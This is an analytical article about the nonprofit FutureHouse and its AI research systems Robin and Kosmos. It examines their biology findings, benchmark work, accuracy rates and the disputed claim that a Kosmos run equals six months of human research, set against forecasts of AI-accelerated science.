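# FutureHouse in the debate over AI-accelerated science

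## What is FutureHouse, and how does its work enter forecasts of faster science?

FutureHouse is a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco that builds AI systems meant to do scientific research, mostly in biology. Sam Rodriques, a physicist and bioengineer, and Andrew White, a chemical engineer who works on machine learning, founded it in 2023. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, provides most of its funding. FutureHouse's web page *We're building an AI scientist* puts its staff at between 10 and 20 people.

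FutureHouse is small, but it comes up often in arguments about how far AI will speed up science, mainly because of two systems. Robin, from 2025, proposes hypotheses and experiments, then analyses the results after people carry out the experiments. Kosmos explores a dataset and the scientific literature for up to 12 hours and writes reports. Edison Scientific, a company spun out of FutureHouse, released Kosmos in November 2025. People who expect a great acceleration cite these systems as early evidence, while critics cite them to show how much still depends on laboratories, clinical trials and human judgement.

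The founders are trying to build what they call an "AI scientist", a system of AI agents that carries out several steps of research. An agent is a language model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as searching papers or running code, to complete a task. FutureHouse's test for success is that a person can give the system a broad quest, such as working out how the human brain works, and the system will come up with hypotheses, conduct experiments, analyse the data and write the paper. Robin and Kosmos both leave the physical experiments to people.

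### The nonprofit and the company

Rodriques traces the idea to his time as a physics doctoral student at MIT, where he studied how the brain works. He told Winn, in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, that even if researchers already had all the information needed to explain the brain, they would not know it, because nobody has time to read all the literature. *Announcing FutureHouse* (Rodriques, 2023) extends this argument to all of biology. New techniques let a laboratory test tens or hundreds of thousands of hypotheses in one experiment, but no scientist has time to think up that many, or to read the thousands of biology papers that appear each day. Rodriques therefore saw human effort as a bottleneck, alongside data and computing power. FutureHouse's ten-year mission was to build "semi-autonomous" AIs for research, and he expected that by the end of it every scientist could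 do 10 or 100 times as many experiments and analyses.

The same announcement committed FutureHouse to running a wet lab, a laboratory for physical experiments on cells, chemicals or animals. Rodriques argued that science, unlike games such as Go, has no rules or definite way to win, so the builders of an AI scientist would need working biologists to tell them whether it was useful. The staff tracked progress with a "Challenge Book" of tasks. Some were routine, like designing short DNA primers for cloning, while others required reasoning, like explaining why one cell in a dataset fails to cluster with the rest. According to Rodriques, no AI system could complete even the simplest of these tasks in November 2023.

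In March 2025 Rodriques told Duoto, in *Meet the Humans Building AI Scientists*, that FutureHouse operated as a nonprofit so that commercial pressure would not affect the quality of its technology, but that demand would probably force a for-profit spinout at some point. The spinout, Edison Scientific, came less than eight months later. In *Announcing Edison Scientific*, Rodriques and White (2025) wrote that users had flooded them with requests for more capacity since they opened a public platform in May, and that senior executives at six of the ten largest drug companies had approached them. They argued that philanthropic money should not go toward building a product, taking payments and supporting customers, and that a company could raise far more capital far more quickly. Part of the staff moved to Edison. The founders would run both organizations "for the time being", with controls against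 self-dealing.

A year later, Rodriques is still chief executive of both FutureHouse and Edison Scientific, according to Edison's website and the Milken Institute's *Samuel Rodriques*, a 2026 biography. Edison also lists White as its chief technology officer. Formally, the two organizations do separate work, with FutureHouse keeping basic biology and educational access while Edison sells the AI scientist to researchers and industry. Edison has grown quickly, raising $70 million in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In *Creating Novel Biotechs Focused on Population-Scale Diseases*, Rodriques (2026) announced a partnership to start new biotech firms. In October 2026, Edison agreed to deploy Kosmos across Pfizer's research and development, according to the news digest on Simplify's *Edison Scientific* page.

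FutureHouse, a nonprofit, repeats the claim on its website that one day of its AI scientist's work matches six months of human research. Edison sells that system, and the same chief executive runs both organizations, so FutureHouse's endorsement is not an independent check on Edison's claims.

### The compressed century and the intelligence explosion

The argument over FutureHouse matters because of two larger forecasts. The first, the "compressed century", comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei predicts that AI will fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years, counted from the arrival of what he calls powerful AI. He pictures this AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

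Amodei estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure living systems or to intervene in them precisely. Many of these discoveries, he argues, could have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He infers that a shortage of talented, creative people held discoveries back, and that enough AI systems working as researchers could raise the rate at least tenfold. At ten times the usual pace, 5 to 10 years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress. He is very sceptical of getting a century of progress in a single year, because experiments take time and some cannot begin until others have finished.

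An intelligence explosion is the rapid growth in AI ability that would follow if AI systems did the research that improves AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue from growth rates. The world's human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The computing power behind the largest AI training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given performance about threefold a year, and improvements made after training add perhaps another factor of three. Together, these amount to effective growth of more than 30-fold a year. This growth barely affects total research effort while AI does only a small share of the world's research. Once AI's share rivals that of people, the total starts to grow at closer to AI's rate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of technological progress would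 probably follow in less than a decade. Their century covers technology in general, whereas Amodei's covers biology and medicine, and he takes the arrival of powerful AI as given.

The two forecasts face different obstacles because AI research happens mostly on computers. To test an idea for a better model, a researcher writes code, trains the model and scores it, and an AI agent with enough chips can in principle do all of this itself. Some work in biology can also be done on computers, such as reading papers or analysing gene data, but eventually somebody has to grow cells or dose mice and wait for the results. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore expect the largest gains in fields like mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, such as in drug development. FutureHouse works on both the computational and the experimental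 sides of biology.

Neither forecast rests on FutureHouse's record, and both appeared before Robin and Kosmos. The AI successes Amodei cites as proof of principle are AlphaFold and AlphaProteo, two protein systems from Google DeepMind, while MacAskill and Moorhouse argue from trends in computing and algorithms. Presenting Kosmos as a sign of the compressed century means fitting later evidence to a prediction made on other grounds, and it fits only loosely. Amodei has in mind a "virtual biologist" that invents methods and directs experiments, by controlling robots or telling people what to do, and he insists that he does not mean a data-analysis tool. Robin, which proposes experiments for people to run, does a small part of that job. Kosmos, which works on data that others have already collected, is closer to a data-analysis tool.

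### What the founders have predicted

Rodriques and White have also made forecasts, and their timetable has shortened sharply. In 2025 they recalled thinking, two years earlier, that it would take ten years to build agents that could do research even semi-autonomously. By November 2025 they wrote that the vision "feels immediately within reach". They cited agents that beat people at literature search, a single system that had combined reading, data analysis and hypothesis generation to make a medically useful discovery, and work done in a day that would take people months. They also wrote that nearly everything they tried had "just worked", which surprised them after careers in wet-lab biology.

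This statement reflects real progress since the Challenge Book of 2023, but it comes from a company's launch announcement and is easy to read too much into. The 2023 vision was for semi-autonomous systems that would augment human scientists. FutureHouse's stricter test requires the AI to conduct the experiments as well, and Rodriques has been frank about how far off that is. He told Duoto in March 2025 that people still designed and performed most of FutureHouse's experiments, and that he expected AI to match human thinking well before robots matched human senses. He said that much of biology is tilting a tube to the light in just the right way to see what is in it.

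His boldest dated forecast appears in Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*, which Nature first published in October 2025. Rodriques described three waves of AI in science: assistants for particular tasks, then systems that develop and evaluate their own hypotheses using literature and data, and finally systems that ask their own questions and run their own experiments without needing humans. He said AI could make a Nobel-worthy discovery "by 2030 at the latest", most likely in materials science or in diseases such as Parkinson's and Alzheimer's. That is early even among enthusiasts. The Nobel Turing Challenge, which the biologist Hiroaki Kitano proposed in 2016, aims for such a discovery by 2050, and Ross King, one of its organisers, thought it might take 10 years or 50.

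It is unclear what would count. The Challenge requires the AI to do the research "fully or highly autonomously". If an AI system proposed a drug target and people then spent three years testing it, the result might satisfy Rodriques but not the Challenge. Nobel committees also tend to wait many years before honouring a discovery, so in 2030 people may well be arguing about whether a finding deserves a prize it has not yet received.

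Two researchers in the same article doubted the forecast for different reasons. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argued that scientists draw on their experience of the world to work out basic principles and ask new questions, while AI systems have only the data people give them. He agreed that AI can accelerate science, but dismissed as hype the idea that a machine will make Nobel-worthy discoveries without human scientists. His objection applies much more to Rodriques's third wave than to a discovery that people and AI make together.

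Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and his colleagues tested 57 AI agents and found that they fully completed specific science-related tasks about 70% of the time. When the agents had to produce an idea, plan and execute an experiment, analyse the data and write a full report, the figure fell to 1%. Errors accumulating over many steps could explain the gap. If a project takes 13 steps, and an agent gets each one right 70% of the time independently of the others, it completes the whole project about 1% of the time. Real projects are messier than that, but the completion rate could rise quickly as agents improve, since an agent that got each step right 95% of the time would finish about half its projects. Downey's figures are from 2025, and developers have since replaced the models he tested with much stronger ones. The results are therefore good evidence that agents were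 far from running whole projects when Rodriques made his forecast, but weak evidence about 2030. Downey said it was not clear how long the limitations would take to overcome.

### FutureHouse as a maker of yardsticks

FutureHouse also enters forecasts less visibly, through benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that researchers use to score AI models. In 2024 it released *LAB-Bench*, a set of 2,457 questions in eight categories. *LAB-Bench* tests tasks that come up in research, whereas most science benchmarks of the time tested knowledge. The tasks include finding a fact in the literature, reading a figure, manipulating a DNA sequence and, in the ProtocolQA category, working with written procedures for laboratory experiments.

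Forecasters can extrapolate from past scores on benchmarks like this. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, does so for several fields and predicts that by 2030 AI will be able to answer open-ended questions about biology protocols. Epoch AI bases this prediction on existing benchmarks, which the report's summary does not name. ProtocolQA is a plausible candidate because it covers a similar subject, but that does not establish that Epoch AI used it. Epoch AI acknowledges that such extrapolations overestimate the pace of progress if a benchmark does not represent the ability it is meant to measure, though it finds some evidence in biology that benchmark scores and real-world progress are correlated.

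White has raised much the same doubt about FutureHouse's own tests. On LitQA, its set of about 250 hard questions about the literature, paid biologists with doctorates scored about 67% and FutureHouse's models 90%, he told Duoto in 2025. But he added that the test was closer to trivia than to real science, and that nobody would know how good the models were until they had worked in a lab. The successor benchmark is meant to come closer to real science. In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), who include Rodriques and White, argue that tests must measure the ability to do meaningful work, not just rote knowledge or even reasoning. In *LifeSciBench*, a 2026 preprint, OpenAI describes the two FutureHouse benchmarks as the closest in spirit to its own, but objects that they still do not thoroughly test expert scientific judgement.

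In 2025 FutureHouse checked the chemistry and biology answers in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI had organised the exam, which has 2,500 very difficult questions across dozens of subjects. FutureHouse had noticed errors in the answer key while running its literature agents on the chemistry and biology questions. Using human review and AI analysis, it concluded that about 29% of those answers were wrong or misleading when judged against published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question, and the rules had not required them to check every answer in full. FutureHouse published a smaller, vetted set of questions as a replacement.

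The exam's makers accepted part of the criticism. They revised their paper and ran their own checks, which put the error rate at 18%, according to a September 2025 update to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a post on the LessWrong forum. Even the lower figure matters to forecasters, because if the key is wrong on 18% of a set of questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 82%. A model that scores higher has matched some of the key's mistakes.

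## What have Robin and Kosmos found, and have the findings held up?

Robin's best-known result concerns ripasudil, a glaucoma drug approved in Japan. In a dish, the drug makes cells from the back of the eye engulf more debris. In May 2025, FutureHouse presented it as a possible treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of irreversible sight loss. Kosmos has seven reported findings, in fields from solar cells to Alzheimer's disease. Most of these results have held up when the data were re-examined, but few have been tested in new experiments. The most striking number in the Robin study fell by three-quarters within a year.

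### Robin's study of macular degeneration

Robin runs three agents in a set order. Crow writes short summaries of the literature, Falcon writes longer ones, and Finch analyses data. In *Robin*, the preprint that introduced the system, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave it only the name of a disease, dry macular degeneration. Robin drew up general questions, reviewed 151 papers to answer them, and listed ten mechanisms that might drive the disease. For each mechanism, Crow described an assay, a laboratory test that could show whether a drug affected it. A language model judge then compared these descriptions in pairs. The top-ranked plan was to boost phagocytosis, the process by which cells engulf debris, in the retinal pigment epithelium (RPE). RPE cells clear away material shed by the eye's light-sensing cells, and they do this poorly in people with the disease.

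Robin then reviewed about 400 more papers and proposed 30 existing drugs. Falcon wrote a report on each, and the judge compared 300 randomly chosen pairs out of the 435 possible. Robin used the wins and losses to estimate a strength *s* for every drug, under a model in which drug A beats drug B with probability *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)). Experts had compared candidates themselves, and FutureHouse used another language model to turn their choices into instructions for the judge. On average, about seven of the judge's top ten were also in the experts' top ten. When shown a pair again, the judge made the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts. The ranking therefore reflects the experts' preferences fairly well, but that doesn't mean it predicts which drugs will work.

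Human researchers then took over and changed the plan. Robin had suggested using either RPE cells from patients or ARPE-19, a commercially available RPE cell line, and the lab used ARPE-19. Robin had also suggested feeding the cells labelled fragments of light-sensing cells, which RPE cells clear in the eye. The lab used fluorescent *E. coli* beads instead because they were available, so the assay measured the uptake of a substitute for those fragments. The researchers took the doses from the literature, choosing the highest where several were reported. They treated the cells with each drug for an hour, added the beads, waited three hours and measured the fluorescence of individual cells.

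Finch analysed the results and picked out Y-27632, a research compound that blocks an enzyme called ROCK. A person who analysed the same data agreed. Finch's conclusions can vary between runs, even with identical data and instructions, because it has to make choices such as which cells to exclude as dead or clumped. Robin can therefore launch ten separate analyses and look for a consensus. Finch also relied heavily on prompts written by experts.

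It is unclear how many drugs Robin needed to get this hit. Ghareeb and colleagues describe testing five candidates in the first round and ten in the second, but Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) report ten in the first round in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*. The preprint's list of doses covers 20 treatments, which fits two rounds of ten better. One success in ten is less impressive than one in five, but still respectable for an early drug screen.

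Robin next suggested sequencing the RNA of cells treated with Y-27632 to see which genes had become more or less active. People ran the experiment and matched the raw sequences to the human genome, and Finch compared treated with untreated cells. ABCA1, a gene for a pump that moves cholesterol and other fats out of cells, was about three times as active in the treated cells. Researchers had already linked a related pump, ABCA4, to macular degeneration, so Ghareeb and colleagues proposed ABCA1 as a possible drug target. Their abstract presents the experiment as explaining how ripasudil works, but the cells had received Y-27632. They acknowledge that any treatment that boosts phagocytosis might cause the same changes. Showing that ABCA1 matters would require blocking it and checking whether the benefit disappears.

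Ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, performed best in the second round. Finch calculated that it increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold compared with untreated cells, but a human analysis of the same experiment found only a 1.75-fold increase. Ghareeb and colleagues put the larger number in the main text, with the smaller one in parentheses. The human analyst had also subtracted background fluorescence, but this correction was minimal and does not obviously explain the gap. A year later, the version in *Nature* gave 1.89-fold for Robin's analysis and 1.75-fold for the human one, according to *Put the Lab in the Loop*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch. The human figure was unchanged, which suggests that FutureHouse corrected the analysis and did not repeat the experiment.

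A 75% to 89% increase is still a real effect in a dish, but it does not show that ripasudil is better than Y-27632, because the lab used ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20 micromolar. Ghareeb and colleagues call for tests at other doses before any firm comparison.

### From the preprint to *Nature*

*Nature* published the Robin paper on 19 May 2026, with narrower claims than the 2025 preprint. Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026) reproduces the new abstract. The preprint described Robin as the first system to automate "the key intellectual steps of the scientific process", while the published version describes it as the first to automate hypothesis generation and data analysis for experimental biology. The published version also replaces "novel treatment" with "promising therapeutic candidates" that showed efficacy in vitro, meaning in cells outside the body. It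 changes "experimental plans" to "experimental directions", which is more accurate because people still had to turn Robin's outlines into working protocols.

One large claim barely changed between the two abstracts, which both call Robin the first AI system to "autonomously discover and validate" new drug candidates with a lab in the loop. The word "autonomously" overstates Robin's independence, because people picked the doses, substituted the beads, ran the experiments and wrote Finch's prompts. They also decide when a candidate is good enough to stop the cycle.

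The new version did add evidence. In *Robin*, an announcement on Edison's website, Ghareeb (2026) reports validation in primary human RPE stem cells, which come from human tissue rather than a long-established cell line. The paper, *A Multi-agent System for Automating Scientific Discovery* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2026), also features a second drug, KL001, which appears to boost phagocytosis by altering the cells' daily rhythm. Silvia Finnemann, whose earlier work on ROCK inhibition and RPE phagocytosis the preprint had cited, is now a co-author. Her expertise makes the biology more credible, but a co-author cannot provide an independent replication.

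Finnemann's earlier work is also relevant to the debate over whether Robin found anything new. ROCK inhibitors were familiar in eye research, and scientists had already proposed them for wet macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina. Ghareeb and colleagues traced how Robin had arrived at Y-27632 and found that its literature search had turned up a paper showing that the compound improved phagocytosis in human RPE cells. In *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Tran he thought the team would readily admit that anyone in the field would have recognised the hypothesis as meaningful. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) likewise describes the hypotheses as largely straightforward, of the form "this drug will work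 for that".

FutureHouse replied that, to its knowledge, nobody had proposed ROCK inhibitors for the dry form of the disease, and that people would have struggled to reach the idea without its agents. It conceded that this was not a "move 37" moment, a reference to the surprising move Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. White told Tran it was "great" that people called the idea obvious in retrospect, because it meant they believed it. He said everyone could debate how obvious it was, but in the end it would help patients.

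Both sides have a point. Robin connected a known drug class, a known effect on RPE cells and a known defect in the disease, and nobody seems to have published that exact combination before. But a specialist might have made the connection in an afternoon if asked, and no clinical evidence yet supports White's prediction about patients. KL001 has a stronger claim to novelty, since Ghareeb writes that, to the team's knowledge, nobody had proposed its mechanism before. But no human has ever taken KL001, so it lacks the established safety record that is the main advantage of an approved drug like ripasudil.

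*Nature* accompanied the paper with an editorial titled "Why AI cannot do good science without humans". Its press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), presents Robin and Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, published the same day, as assistants for researchers, not replacements. Both teams told the journal that a scientist would always be in the loop. By contrast, in FutureHouse's 2025 announcement, Rodriques and colleagues called the intellectual framework behind the discovery "entirely AI-driven".

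### How Kosmos works, and its seven findings

Robin works through a short series of steps on one disease, whereas Kosmos starts from a dataset and a broad objective. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu et al., 2025) describes a system that works in cycles, with up to 20 per run in the paper's tests. In each cycle, Kosmos assigns up to ten tasks to parallel copies of two agents, one that analyses data and one that searches the literature. It stores summaries of their results in a "world model", a structured record that all the agents share, and uses it to choose the next tasks. The world model is meant to keep Kosmos from losing coherence after a limited number of actions, as earlier systems tended to do. An average run involves about 200 agent tasks, 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. At the end, Kosmos writes three or four reports in which every statement links to a paper or to the code behind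 it.

Mitchener and colleagues present seven discoveries. They class the first three in the table as reproductions of existing work and the other four as new contributions.

| Finding | What Kosmos did | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling shifts mouse brains towards recycling nucleotides | Reproduced a result unpublished at the time | Nine of its top 15 metabolites matched the original analysis |
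| Humidity during heating strongly affects perovskite solar cells | Reproduced a preprint | Original analysis found the same failure zone |
| Neuron connections follow log-normal distributions in several species | Reproduced a preprint | Rerun with older models gave the same main results |
| Higher SOD2 protein in the blood may reduce heart scarring | Added support and a possible mechanism | 31 of 32 proteins matched a human analysis |
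| A DNA variant may protect against type 2 diabetes through the gene SSR1 | Devised a ranking of variants and proposed a mechanism | Other genetic databases gave some support |
| Proteins around neurons decline after tau builds up in Alzheimer's disease | Applied a new way to time the decline | A separate gene-activity dataset showed a similar fall |
| Ageing neurons may lose enzymes that protect them from immune cells | Proposed a new mechanism | Other mouse and human datasets showed a similar pattern |

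The reproductions are useful because the answers already existed, so people could check Kosmos's results against them. The neuron study is the least clean test of the three because its preprint appeared in February 2025, before the training cutoff of some of the models that Kosmos used. The answer might have been in their training data, so Mitchener and colleagues ran Kosmos again with models whose training ended before the preprint appeared, and it still found both main results. Kosmos also made mistakes. One of its statistical tests wrongly rejected the similarity between species, and the researchers discarded some of its fitted curves because their averages were impossible.

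The findings labeled "new contribution" vary in how new they are and how well the evidence supports them. For SOD2, Kosmos had instructions about which statistical packages to use, and a human team working on the same data had also found SOD2 to be the strongest candidate. Kosmos went further by suggesting that a DNA variant disrupts a site where a small RNA molecule binds, but the site does not match any in current prediction databases. In the diabetes study, Kosmos's proposed link between the variant and a regulatory protein called ATF3 rests partly on a p-value of 0.042, which is weak support because Kosmos had searched several databases for 12 possible regulators. The paper classifies only the last finding in the table as a discovery that human researchers had not already made.

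### The flippase finding

Mathieu Bourdenx, a neuroscientist at University College London, and his colleagues wanted to know why neurons are so vulnerable to ageing in the entorhinal cortex, one of the first areas that Alzheimer's disease damages. They asked Kosmos to compare these neurons with hardier ones elsewhere in the cortex, using data from the brains of mice aged 6 to 28 months.

Kosmos found that a gene called *Atp10a* was more active in the vulnerable neurons of old mice. Its literature search showed that the gene makes a flippase, an enzyme that moves fatty molecules from the outer to the inner side of a cell's membrane. Kosmos then found that *Atp10a* activity in the vulnerable neurons fell with age. It checked whether other flippases made up for the loss, but nine of them had declined too. Flippases normally keep a molecule called phosphatidylserine on the inside of the membrane.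 When it reaches the outside, it acts as an "eat me" signal to microglia, the brain's immune cells. Kosmos proposed that ageing neurons lose flippases, expose the signal and are eaten. Consistent with this, genes involved in engulfing cells had become more active in the microglia.

The researchers had Edison's data analysis agent test the claim several times on the same data, and it confirmed the pattern. They also found a weaker form of the pattern in a mouse dataset from another group. In human brain tissue, flippase activity in the entorhinal cortex was lower at an early stage of Alzheimer's disease than in people whose cortex was still free of the disease's tangles. Flippase activity had not fallen in a region the disease reaches later.

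This is the most interesting of the seven findings, and the human data make it less likely to be a quirk of one set of mice. Still, all the evidence is about gene activity. Mitchener and colleagues do not report measuring phosphatidylserine on the surface of the neurons or seeing microglia eat them. The starting clue also fits poorly with the conclusion, because in old mice the vulnerable neurons had more *Atp10a* activity than the hardy ones. Perhaps the decline with age matters more than the level. An experiment that restored flippases in ageing mice and counted the surviving neurons would be a much stronger test.

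### How often Kosmos is wrong

To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative. Expert scientists tried to confirm each one with their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had cited. The experts supported 79.4% of the statements overall, including 85.5% of those about data analysis, 82.1% of those about the literature and 57.9% of interpretations, which combine the two.

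These percentages work out to 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19. With only 19 interpretations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 80%. The test was also slightly more lenient than ordinary use, because when an expert was unsure due to a badly worded or incomplete statement, the researchers clarified it or supplied more information and asked again.

Kosmos presents each discovery as a narrative of about 25 claims, so at an overall accuracy of 79.4%, about five claims per narrative will be wrong on average. If errors were spread at random, only about one narrative in 300 would have none. In practice errors probably cluster, which would leave more narratives free of errors and some with many more than five.

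Interpretations, which tell a reader what a result means, made up 19% of the statements but 38% of the errors. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Evaluators also found that it made excessively strong claims. It sometimes invents its own measures, which may be statistically sound but hard to understand. The links to code and papers help a reader trace a claim, but there is no reliable automated way to tell whether it is correct, new and important, so an expert has to check. The time this takes has to be subtracted from any estimate of how much work a run saves, such as Edison's six months.

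### Reanalysis and replication

The 85.5% figure for data analysis measures computational reproducibility, or whether someone who analyses the same data again gets the same result. Reanalysis can catch a coding error or a badly chosen test, but finding out that the original experiment was a fluke takes experimental replication, in which someone does the experiment again, ideally in another laboratory. The check on the flippase finding was between the two, since the finding reappeared in data that other groups had collected for other purposes.

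Kosmos is also inconsistent between runs. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that several runs on the same problem may not converge on the same discoveries, and that small changes in the wording of an objective can send Kosmos in a different direction. In preliminary runs for three of the seven findings (brain cooling, SOD2 and diabetes), which the paper does not show, the results changed depending on how people had prepared the data. The seven successes are therefore a poor guide to what the next user will get, although a scientist may not mind if one run misses a discovery that another makes, as long as the discovery is true.

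Robin's results have had somewhat more testing than Kosmos's. Human analysts confirmed Finch's conclusions from the same raw data, according to the trade magazine Clinical Laboratory International, and the work in primary human cells was a new experiment. But FutureHouse and its collaborators did that work themselves, and neither FutureHouse nor Edison mentioned replication by an outside laboratory when they announced the *Nature* paper. Mitchener and colleagues report no completed wet-lab test of Kosmos's four new contributions, though experiments on SOD2 were under way in November 2025.

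Other AI scientists have a similar gap. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) note that laboratories have confirmed findings from several such systems, but describe the full loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, as "still often anecdotal". Robin has completed that loop in one published study, moving from Y-27632 to ripasudil. Kosmos, which cannot order experiments or fetch new public data itself, has not yet completed it.

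## Is a Kosmos run worth six months of research, and what would that say about AI research?

The claim that one Kosmos run equals six months of research comes from a poll of seven scientists. Each gave Edison a research objective, Edison ran Kosmos on it, and the scientist read the output and estimated how long it would have taken to reach the same conclusions. Mitchener and colleagues report that the answers averaged 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of 2.49. With only seven answers, the average among similar scientists could plausibly be from about four to eight months, and that range assumes people are good at estimating how long research would take.

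The scientists' estimates in the Kosmos poll may not be reliable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied open-source software developers in early 2025 and found that tasks took them 19% longer with AI tools than without. The host of AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview with a METR researcher, points out that the developers were also bad at judging how much the tools had helped. METR (2026) wrote in a February update that AI had probably become more helpful to developers since then, but this does not make their self-assessments more reliable. The Kosmos poll asked for a harder judgment, because the scientists had to imagine months of work they had never done. They were also Edison's collaborators, and may have wanted the project to succeed.

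A better method is to assign people to tools at random and measure what they achieve. METR piloted this in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), giving participants eight hours to speed up a model-training script with help from one of two Anthropic models. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Edison's paper and launch post report no such test of Kosmos.

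### Two other estimates

In the launch post, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) wrote that the six-month figure had shocked them and that human estimates of time saved are "intrinsically suspect". They therefore offered two other estimates, both of about four months.

One is a tally of the work in an average run. Kosmos reads 1,500 papers and carries out 166 data analyses. Mitchener and colleagues assumed that an expert would need 15 minutes per paper and two hours per analysis, which comes to 375 hours of reading and 332 hours of analysis. The total of 707 hours is 4.1 months at 174 working hours a month. The result depends heavily on the reading time:

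| Minutes per paper | Hours of reading | Hours of analysis | Total in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 125 | 332 | 2.6 |
| 15 | 375 | 332 | 4.1 |
| 30 | 750 | 332 | 6.2 |
| 60 | 1,500 | 332 | 10.5 |

The tally matches the poll almost exactly at half an hour per paper, but is less than half as large at five minutes. A scientist might spend an hour on an important paper and a few seconds on an irrelevant one, so it's hard to know which row is right. Most scientists also wouldn't read 1,500 papers to answer one question. If 150 were enough, at 15 minutes each, the total would fall to 2.1 months.

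Two hours per analysis is plausible, since the average analysis involves about 250 lines of code. But Rodriques and Hinks justified the figure by noting that it matched METR's estimate of the software tasks that AI agents could then complete. That estimate measured the difficulty of tasks agents could manage, so it is weak evidence of how long a person would need for the analyses Kosmos ran. If each analysis took one hour, the total would be 3.1 months.

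The other estimate comes from the three findings that Kosmos reproduced. The original work took about four months in each case, and Rodriques and Hinks wrote that Kosmos recovered the core finding in a single run. They consider this measure much more objective than the poll, though they acknowledge that they do not know how much of those months the scientists spent on the finding. It is the best of the three estimates because it starts from work that people did. Still, three cases are very few, and the brain-cooling result was sensitive to how people prepared the data. Kosmos also had an advantage over the original teams because somebody had already assembled a dataset that contained a result worth finding and written an objective that pointed towards it.

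### What the estimates leave out

The tally measures the work Kosmos did, which may be much more than the problem required. Rodriques and Hinks warned that Kosmos often "goes down rabbit holes" or chases irrelevant findings. A run that spent half its analyses this way would still count as 4.1 months of work. The two often run Kosmos several times on the same objective to explore different lines of research, so one useful result may take more than one run.

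None of the estimates include the time needed to produce the data that Kosmos starts from. Its flippase finding used brain tissue from mice up to 28 months old, so raising the oldest animals took more than two years before any analysis could begin. The estimates also leave out the time people spend checking the reports. Checking the 102 statements in Edison's accuracy test from scratch would take about 160 hours, or most of a month, at the tally's rates of two hours per analysis and 15 minutes per paper, with both counted for each interpretation. Following Kosmos's links to its code and sources should be faster, and few users will check everything, but those who check less will miss more of the errors.

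Edison's results for shorter runs raise another problem. Rodriques and Hinks describe the estimated research time as growing linearly with the length of a run, but Mitchener and colleagues report that it only "roughly" doubled between cycle 5 and cycle 20, a fourfold increase in length. If 20 cycles are worth 6.14 months and five are worth about half that, a straight line through both points would make a run of no cycles worth about two months. A more natural reading is that returns diminish and the early cycles find much of what is valuable. Rodriques and Hinks also expect that much longer runs might eventually lose value, because Kosmos becomes more likely to pursue spurious correlations.

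FutureHouse leaves these caveats off its website, where it states the six-month claim as fact without mentioning the poll. It adds that one researcher using its AI scientist can do what previously took an entire team.

It would be fairer to say that a good Kosmos run, given suitable data, can produce an analysis that would have taken a scientist weeks or months, though the result still has to be checked. Nobody has shown how often a run is that good. This may not matter much to customers, since at the launch price of $200 a run would be a bargain even if it saved only a week, but it matters a lot more to anyone who wants to use the six-month figure in a forecast.

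### The dispute over time horizons

Rodriques and Hinks used the six-month figure to question METR's best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a human expert would need for a task that the model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR has skilled people attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

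In November 2025, leading models had horizons of a few hours. Rodriques and Hinks argued that if Kosmos could do six months of work, evaluations like METR's were "likely overly simplistic", because the longest task an agent can manage depends on the kind of task. They put GPT-4o's horizon at 4 to 15 minutes, but said that PaperQA2, FutureHouse's literature agent, could use the model to write well-cited Wikipedia-style articles. They also said GPT-5 could produce mathematical proofs that would probably take a person longer than its horizon, which they put at roughly four hours.

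METR estimates about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. Its error bars have historically spanned a factor of about two in each direction, so four hours is near the top of the plausible range. The range for GPT-4o also looks like an error bar, around a central estimate of about eight minutes. Replacing four hours with METR's estimate for GPT-5 slightly helps Rodriques and Hinks's case, since a proof that takes a person more than four hours exceeds 2 hours and 17 minutes by even more.

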